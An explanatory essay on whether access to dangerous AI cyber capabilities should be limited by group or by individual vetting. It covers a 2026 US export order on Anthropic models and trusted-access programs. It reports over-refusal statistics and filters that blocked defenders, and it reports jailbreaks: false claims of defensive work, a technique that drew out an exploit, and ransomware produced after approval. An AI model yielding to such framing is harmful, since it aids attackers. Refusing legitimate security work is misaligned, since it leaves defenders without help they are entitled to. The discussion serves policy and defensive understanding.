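# Individual Screening or Blanket Restrictions: Who Should Have Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities?

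## What is the choice between excluding groups and assessing individuals?

Some AI models can find weaknesses in software, write programs that exploit them, or guide laboratory work with dangerous microbes. These abilities are *dual-use* because defenders and scientists need them for legitimate work and criminals want them for harmful purposes. Whoever controls such a model can restrict access to these abilities in two basic ways. They can exclude a whole group, such as everyone in a given country, or they can assess applicants individually, checking who they are, what work they do and how they behave once they have access. Blood services have faced much the same choice. Many countries used to bar men who have sex with men (MSM) from giving blood but now ask every donor the same questions, and researchers have measured the results.

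Two users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, show why the decision is hard. One is Helton, a security researcher. In April 2026, according to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), he asked Claude to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records or shares a change to code. Anthropic's filter blocked the question. He applied to the company's verification program and received approval a few days later.

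The other is an extortionist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters who broke into a software vendor, used Claude to understand developer and login interfaces, and took data from thousands of the vendor's customers. The attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they were also extorting.

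How does this developer feature behave, and what can one do with it? Either of them could have typed that.

### What a request reveals about the person sending it

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could come from the company's own engineer or from an intruder who has just copied the code. They also tested two requests that asked for identical actions and differed only in their opening lines. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other, so the outcome depended on text that a liar could easily write. According to Anthropic, attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing.

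In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested how well current systems separate safe requests from risky ones. For each of 430 tasks built around known vulnerabilities, they asked ten models for an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit. They counted analyses and the weaker proofs of concept as safe, and the stronger proofs and all exploits as risky. Seven of the models were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through a company's service. Five of these seven refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. Nearly all refusals by closed models came from the companies' *safeguard classifiers*, automated filters that rate requests or answers and block the ones that look dangerous.

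On that study's main measure (the share of safe requests served, plus the share of risky requests refused, minus one), none of the ten models scored higher than a rule based only on the type of task would. Serving every analysis and refusing everything else would score 0.733, while the best model scored 0.724.

Human experts also disagree about which exploits are risky. Three security specialists graded how much each proof of concept would help an attacker, and Saebo and colleagues found that any two grades agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82 percent of the time. Adding a stated purpose to a request, such as a penetration test for a client, did not reliably help models separate safe requests from risky ones. Of five models tested this way, three barely changed, one helped less often with safe requests, and one helped more often with risky ones. The study also treats every exploit request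 as one that a model should refuse, although professional testers write exploits for a living, so its "correct refusals" include refusals of people like Helton.

Such refusals can harm people defending against attacks. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, which involved more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' filters blocked this work because it required submitting real attack commands. The intruder, meanwhile, was not bound by any usage policy. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

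### Two approaches, and three kinds of category

When a request alone doesn't show whether to grant access, an AI company has to consider who is asking. A *category restriction* refuses access to everyone in a group without examining the individual. An *individual assessment* is a decision about one applicant based on that person's identity, conduct, credentials or purpose. It usually relies on a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a practice from banking in which a firm verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their intentions, before and during service. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards for users who pass such a check runs a *trusted access program*. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed filters of this kind, which would withhold dual-use cyber capabilities from everyone except authorized researchers.

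The word "category" covers rules of rather different kinds, and arguments about them go wrong when people mix them up.

Some rules sort people by traits they can do little to change, such as nationality or age. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) introduces the subject with the example of some European football stadiums that have considered refusing all English spectators because a small minority of them are violent.

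Other rules sort by *organization or place*, such as the country where a company's owners are based or the region an account connects from. These attributes are weaker evidence about any one person. They are also easier to change or disguise, since a firm can set up a subsidiary and a user can route a connection through another country.

A third group of rules sorts *capabilities*, and the company refuses a particular use to everybody. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity work into four classes. It set out to block "prohibited" uses, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems, although it knew that defenders regularly practise some of the techniques on the list. It also blocked "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and writing exploits, until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. The other two classes were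 low-risk and benign uses, but even there Anthropic deliberately blocked some harmless requests as a safety margin against missing dangerous ones.

Anthropic explained its high-risk class by saying that legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Refusing the capability to everyone was a substitute for an individual assessment that the company could not yet carry out well enough. On its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic combined the two approaches by keeping the prohibited class closed to everyone and letting verified professionals apply for access to the high-risk class. The separation between the classes did not fully hold, because Helton found after his approval that Claude would write ransomware for him, which the program was supposed to rule out.

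Capability rules can also depend on *uplift*, which is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to cause a given harm compared with other available means. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could find, and was less strict about the rest. A restriction based on uplift should loosen as competitors catch up, whereas nothing in a rule about nationality would make it expire.

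### Individual assessment also sorts people into classes

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar at Harvard, argued that assessing individuals is a finer way of sorting people into groups, not the opposite of it. He set out much of the case in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book on profiling.

The chapter starts with a real lawsuit. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road at night in Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but she could show that only one company held a licence to run buses on that route. The courts would not let a jury hear the case, because the odds, however good, were not "direct" evidence about this particular bus. Schauer then imagines that Smith had glimpsed the company's name through fog, without her glasses, on a bus speeding away from her. A jury would almost certainly have heard that evidence, even though it might well be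 less reliable than the licence.

Schauer also questions whether direct evidence is as direct as it seems. A blind passenger in Smith's car might testify from the sound alone that the vehicle was a bus. His testimony would clearly depend on the generalization that most sounds of that type have come from buses. Eyesight depends on generalizations too, but sighted people don't notice. An individual inquiry also leaves out most facts about the individual, because rules fix in advance which facts are relevant. Schauer concludes that the general and the particular differ in degree more than in kind. He puts it more sharply in a later book, quoted in Liu and Liang (2020), where he writes that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes".

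The point carries over fairly easily to AI access. A reviewer who approves a penetration tester because she has a known employer and a signed client contract is relying on the generalization that people with such papers do not rob their clients, which is true of most but not all of them. Anthropic describes an espionage operation in which two operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. On paper, he would have looked like a promising young professional.

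So the disagreement is over how fine the classes should be, starting with which facts count. Decision-makers tend to use the facts they can see. After the attacks of September 2001, Schauer told Harvard Magazine, flight attendants had far more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert with a one-way ticket bought in cash than a young man who looked Middle Eastern, but they could see only the second profile from the aisle. Similarly, an AI company can immediately see a customer's billing address but can't see the customer's intentions.

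Whether individual assessment works better than a blanket rule depends partly on how well someone checks the facts. Schauer uses an old example from legal philosophy, a rule that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet. The rule excludes silent bicycles but allows loud radios. A guard who judged each object by its noise would do better in theory, but if guards are careless or biased, the blunt rule may produce fewer mistakes. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, a review of Schauer's finished book, Stein reports that Schauer found the same pattern in predictions of which criminals will reoffend, where formulas do better than case-by-case judgment.

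The two approaches also differ in who bears their errors. A group rule burdens every harmless member of the group because of the dangerous ones. Schauer, for example, pays more to insure a sports car because other sports-car owners take risks. He says he could prove that he does not drive like them, but nobody gives him the chance. Individual assessment shifts the burden to harmless people who lack the right documents, such as a self-taught researcher with no employer.

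Schauer defends group rules only when evidence supports the generalizations behind them. He rejects spurious generalizations, in which he includes much racial profiling. Arena (2025), in *On the discomfort…*, argues that accuracy is not enough, because even an accurate stereotype can wrong people, for example by disregarding their individuality. Schauer's argument shows that individual assessment also relies on generalization, but we would have to count mistakes to learn whether it makes fewer of them than a group rule in a given case.

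### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a powerful model and ten of them intend serious harm. The *base rate*, the share of dangerous people among all applicants before screening, is one in a thousand. Suppose also that 2,000 of the applicants, including six of the ten dangerous ones, come from one country. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

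| Rule | Dangerous people admitted | Harmless people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse the one country | 4 | 1,994 |
| Assess each applicant, with nine in ten judged correctly | 1 | 999 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,990 |

The middle column counts *false admissions*, people who got in but should not have. The right-hand column counts *false exclusions*, people turned away who would have done no harm. The bottom row shows what a capability restriction does.

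Applicants from the country are six times as likely to be dangerous as the others, so the generalization about them is sound. Yet 99.7 percent of the people the country rule excludes are harmless. Individual assessment admits fewer dangerous applicants and excludes fewer harmless ones, but only because the example assumes it is accurate. If it caught only five of the ten dangerous applicants, it would admit more of them than the country rule does.

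Even the accurate assessment refuses 1,008 people to stop nine, because the base rate is low. People tend to misjudge the effect of low base rates, which Schauer illustrates with an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85 percent of taxis are green and 15 percent are blue, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that a blue taxi caused an accident. Most people believe the witness. But if taxis of both colors are equally likely to have accidents, then in 100 accidents the witness would correctly report 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue. The taxi was therefore more likely green (17 in 29, or 59 percent).

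*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all screening and testing. It depends on how many dangerous people get through and how much damage each can do. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. One false admission in the table could therefore do little harm or outweigh everything else in it.

### Why blood donation is a useful comparison

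The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees blood collection, and its *Have You Given Blood Lately?* lists five layers of protection, which amount to three stages. Blood centres first *select* people by questioning donors and checking them against lists of people already under *deferral*, a temporary or permanent refusal. They then *test* each donation for infections and quarantine it until the results are in. Finally, they *monitor* by investigating and reporting problems. AI companies use a similar sequence. Access rules and identity checks select the users, classifiers test their requests, and staff look for misuse afterwards and ban the accounts responsible.

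In both systems the selection stage matters because the test that follows it has gaps. A blood test cannot detect an infection during the *window period*, the first days after a person catches it, so a service has to decide whom to accept before it can know who is safe. It can select by group or by individual conduct, and donor rules have long used both. The FDA lists travel to malarial areas alongside recent tattoos and a history of injecting drugs. Blood donation is an especially useful case because researchers can count infections among donors before and after a country changes its selection rule, and compare them.

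The two cases also differ in intent and possible harm, which affects every later comparison. Most donors mean well, and those who carry an infection often don't know it, whereas attackers know their own intent and the persistent ones keep probing the safeguards. Attackers can also use an honest person's identity. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys belonging to legitimate customers. One infected donation can reach only the few patients who receive its components, while the extortionist's single break-in reached thousands of organizations, and misuse in biology could in principle go much further. An AI company may therefore need a far lower rate of false admission than a blood service could accept.

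## How do governments and AI companies restrict access by category?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The industry's other, less publicized category rules also depend on using a group as a proxy for some danger and finding out who belongs to it.

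### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organizations doing defensive security work. Three days after the release, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

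Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), which is how the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence services.

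The stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which cites a copy seen by Reuters. Lutnick did not set out his evidence. Anthropic understood from officials that they were worried about a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Another motive may have been the White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays from a Semafor report. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that officials had not raised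 this when they discussed the jailbreak.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, which other public models would do without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a product over such a finding would halt new releases across the industry if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

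Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak provided no uplift. But Anthropic was testing a complaint against its own product, and its tests covered only one technique. It also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

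### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the shutdown happened because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Under a category restriction, a company doesn't have to judge whether each applicant is dangerous, but it still has to check whether each one belongs to the category. A stadium that refuses English spectators, for example, has to look at everyone's passport. Without individual checks, a company legally required to apply the restriction can either break the law or refuse everyone. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, it would refuse all 10,000 instead of only the 2,000 who come from one country.

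In April, Anthropic had begun verifying some users' identities by asking them to take a live selfie while holding a government document, which TechNode (2026) says typically takes no more than five minutes. But it asked only in particular situations, and it said Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. Many identity documents, such as driving licences, also don't establish a person's nationality.

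Business customers posed a harder problem. Many of them connect their own software to Claude through an API (application programming interface), so Anthropic may never deal with the person behind a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee's or contractor's use of such a tool, even indirect use, could count as a deemed export. A software firm in Ohio, for example, would have had to work out which of its staff were foreign, which internal tools called Fable 5, and whether any of those tools switched to the newest model automatically. The duty to check nationality would have passed from Anthropic to thousands of companies with no more experience of it than Anthropic had.

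Soon after the shutdown, Anthropic revised its privacy policy so that from 8 July it could ask consumers to verify their age or identity. Techzine suggested that the company might want these checks so it could bring the models back. But the revision didn't cover business and API customers, so it could not have solved the problem of foreign staff using their employers' tools.

The penalty for a mistake also affects how many people outside the category a rule excludes. Anthropic faced criminal liability if it let one foreigner through, so it had good reason to exclude everybody. The checks behind its own rule against users in China are also imperfect, and some of those users get through, but nobody shuts the service down as a result.

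### Critics and defenders

Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They mainly argued that the order took tools from people protecting systems and left attackers with alternatives. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they considered Anthropic's models good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and believed Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals piloting it.

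Others objected to the choice of category. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration. Ball said the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China but now proposed to keep its best models from Britain. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home.

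The legal objections were more technical. Commerce had sent is-informed letters before, typically to restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown points out that the department had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

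Four members of the House of Representatives raised some of these points with Lutnick in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the dangerous capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what would justify lifting the order.

The order's defenders blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sacks also called Mythos a cyberweapon and argued that any bypass that let people operate it was serious, however narrow. Peter Girnus,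 a security researcher, wrote that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not, as the press had suggested, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

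These arguments support making Anthropic repair its safeguards, but they do much less to justify sorting users by nationality, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Nationality probably became the category because the available tool was export law, which regulates what foreigners receive. Kessler nearly said this when he told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

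### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 while the American public still could not use Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because the government knew who its users were.

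Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, in which he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. His letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

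The main technical change was a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Foreigners regained access to the model, but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes the model less helpful to programmers of every nationality.

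### Countries and owners

AI companies had been excluding whole countries long before June. OpenAI lists the places where customers may use its API and states that "our API is not supported" anywhere else. Using it elsewhere can get an account blocked or suspended. Anthropic's similar list, *Where can I access Claude?*, omits China and Afghanistan. OpenAI's list includes Afghanistan, so a programmer in Kabul can use OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's.

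Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the company's regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". A country therefore serves as a proxy for several things, including the laws that apply there and its government's intentions. Because the rule is based on location, a Chinese citizen living in Canada may use Claude, but a Canadian on a business trip to Shanghai may not. Under Lutnick's order, neither could have used Fable 5 in either place.

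Companies can enforce a location rule only roughly, since users can disguise where they are. Anthropic's help pages list "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons it may ban an account after an identity check, and Anthropic offers an appeal form to people who think it has made a mistake. TechNode describes the identity check as a barrier for Chinese users in particular. The check may also block people whom the location rule permits, since a passport shows nationality but doesn't show where someone currently is. For example, a Chinese student in Paris could be entitled to an account but come under suspicion because of their passport.

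Anthropic also found that Chinese firms were getting around its location rule through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organizations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies with headquarters in such a region. The change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder.

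Anthropic uses ownership as a proxy for legal pressure. It argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the company's staff would find this hard to resist whatever their "personal preferences". Anthropic also feared *distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. The legal argument deliberately sets individual character aside, since checking an employee's honesty achieves little if the danger comes from an order that an honest employee would have to obey. This is a better argument for restricting a whole category than any offered for the June order, although it applies equally to a Singapore subsidiary that makes games and has never dealt with a government.

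Anthropic enforces the rule with detection systems that it keeps changing and with partners who help it find and ban accounts, The Free Press Journal reports. Ownership can be hard to trace through layers of holding companies. A determined firm can also hide its identity entirely, which makes it much harder to find than the game maker in Singapore would be if it signed up under its own name. According to the same outlet, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held tens of millions of exchanges with Claude through thousands of fake accounts.

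### A closed list of partners

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity, restricts Mythos to named organizations. Anthropic has announced an extension of the program to about 150 new organizations. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic still limited access to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

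Someone has to assess each partner before adding it to the list, so for those inside, this is a form of individual assessment. For those outside, it is a category restriction. A place on the list stands in for trustworthiness and a defensive purpose, but absence from it may mean only that Anthropic has never looked at the organization. Two people who maintain a widely used piece of open-source software might put Mythos to better use than many large companies would. (Anthropic's verification program for individual professionals, through which Helton gained approval, is separate and relaxes the safeguards on less powerful models.)

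Membership is easy to confirm because the list names specific organizations, but the people using the model are those organizations' employees and contractors, and occasionally intruders. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to the restricted model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. A closed list reduces the number of access points Anthropic has to monitor, but each partner must also secure its own.

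A government can impose a nationality condition on a company's list of approved users, as the June order showed. Anthropic had already chosen its Glasswing partners, some of them abroad, but the government's exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for US organizations. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for the foreign partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that losing access had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies.

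### Ages and uses

Age limits, by contrast, mainly protect the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) requires users to be "at least 18 years old" or to have reached the local age of consent to such services, whichever is higher. The rule uses age as a proxy for maturity, so it excludes even a capable 17-year-old programmer, though only for a year. Users promise to give correct account information, and under the revised privacy policy Anthropic may ask for proof. The check can also affect adults who don't want to provide a passport scan and a facial template. Techzine found it unclear what happens to those who refuse, with possibilities ranging from extra filters to a complete block.

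The remaining kind of category rule blocks a use for all customers, as Anthropic does with ransomware. It treats the type of request as a proxy for the user's intention. A classifier reads the text to decide whether a request is of the blocked type, so users don't have to show identification. That helps explain why Anthropic could tighten this kind of rule within two weeks in June but could not sort its users by nationality.

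Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests. This safety margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable releasing. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique, the jailbreak that led to the worldwide shutdown, fell within this margin and unlocked routine defensive work.

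The margin also affects people outside the intended target. A programmer whose debugging resembles a search for vulnerabilities will trigger the filter, regardless of her identity or record. Since July, Anthropic has notified such users and passed their requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so she still gets an answer. The nationality rule had left her with no access to Fable 5.

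## How does individual screening for high-risk AI uses work?

A security professional who keeps running into these filters can ask the company to loosen them for her. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programs for cybersecurity and separate ones for biology.

A company that screens individuals needs to check whether an applicant is who she says she is, whether she is qualified, and whether her purpose is legitimate. Once she has access, it also needs to check whether her conduct fits that purpose. Evidence for one of these is often useless for another. A passport helps establish identity but doesn't show skill, and a certificate in penetration testing doesn't show that its holder is honest.

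### Applying to Anthropic's program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's verification program offered a single level of access on its Opus and Sonnet models. The program was free, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. On 6 October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added recent Mythos models, previously limited to selected partners. Most programmers don't need to apply. The generally available models will review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts for anyone, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

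A freelance researcher who hunts for bugs in exchange for bounties, for example, needs a paid plan and must apply as either an individual or a business. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access. She presents a physical government document, such as a passport or driving licence (Anthropic does not accept photocopies), and may have to take a live selfie. She then describes her security work and how she will use Claude, and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For this tier, it does not ask for certificates, references or examples of past work.

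It does set conditions on how members protect their accounts. They must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They must also replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect to Claude, at least every seven days. Under that rule, the political hacker who worked for a month on stolen keys would have had to steal new ones every week. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier and will require login methods that resist phishing. These conditions make it harder for somebody else to use the researcher's approval, but they don't help Anthropic judge whether she is trustworthy.

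When a company applies, one of its administrators submits its legal name, address and registration number. If it wants Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and writing exploits, it also has to prove that it does such work. A testing firm can do this with a single item in its own name, such as an accreditation from a body like CREST, which certifies security testers, or a recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof can instead qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

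Companies that test their own systems must name the team, its leader and its approximate size. They must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certificates, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. They also have to show that they run a proper security program, for instance through a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Government teams face similar requirements but don't have to show that they run a security program. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

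Schauer's point about individual assessment applies here. Two respected testers who founded a firm eleven months ago cannot use the longer route, because Anthropic treats a year of registration as a sign of a genuine business. This requirement rests on a generalization about young firms. That generalization is more precise than one about foreigners, and the founders will meet the requirement in a month, but until then it excludes them without anyone considering their work.

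The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government. Even an applicant that runs a power grid has to show that it is authorized to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
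|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
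| Proof required | Identity or business verification, description of work | Also evidence of testing work, which varies with the type of organization | Also authorization to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication, API keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
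| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Anthropic enforces some of the security controls through software, which keeps a workspace (a separate area within a customer's account) inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as background checks on staff, it relies on the organization's own declaration.

### After approval

An organization with Red Team Access can give it to up to 75 people. Its administrator can add them without a new application to Anthropic, provided they meet the security requirements and belong to the team named in the organization's application. Anthropic therefore assesses the organization and leaves it to assess the individuals. For most people who use the more dangerous capabilities, the individual assessment consists of whatever checks their employer made when hiring them.

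Approval covers only internal work by default. A penetration testing firm with Red Team Access must register each service separately before using it for clients, which takes about another week. In a typical arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers prompt the model themselves. Such products would extend the relaxed safeguards to people Anthropic had never checked.

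Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, namely the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), damage to the physical world, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", a rule that will miss people who hide their intent. Enforcement is imperfect. Helton got Claude to produce ransomware after his approval in the spring, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused work that their tier permits.

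Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people also review the conversations that automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which many companies buy access to Claude, does not yet support this human review, so only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the program there. Anthropic plans to replace such exemptions with a system in which customers store the data themselves. Customers will then also be responsible for any human review by default, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This protects their secrets, but it also makes each company responsible for catching its own dishonest employees.

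Anthropic alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access, and can do so at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants who fail can try again after seven days. Those who ask for a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request.

### OpenAI's program from February to November

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It justified the program on the grounds that requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" are ambiguous (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity to reduce refusals, while researchers who wanted more permissive models had to join an invitation-only program. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, individuals verified their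 identity with a photo of a government document, which a company called Persona processed.

On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added more tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that OpenAI preferred individual checks because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted to base access on clear and objective criteria, such as identity verification, and intended to automate the checks over time to reduce manual decisions.

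Large organizations, however, had a separate way to get access. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that individuals verified themselves on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI account representative. Two days after the expansion, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organizations, about half of them banks and other financial firms. OpenAI also reached smaller companies through a $10 million fund for free usage, whose first recipients included the security firms Socket and Trail of Bits.

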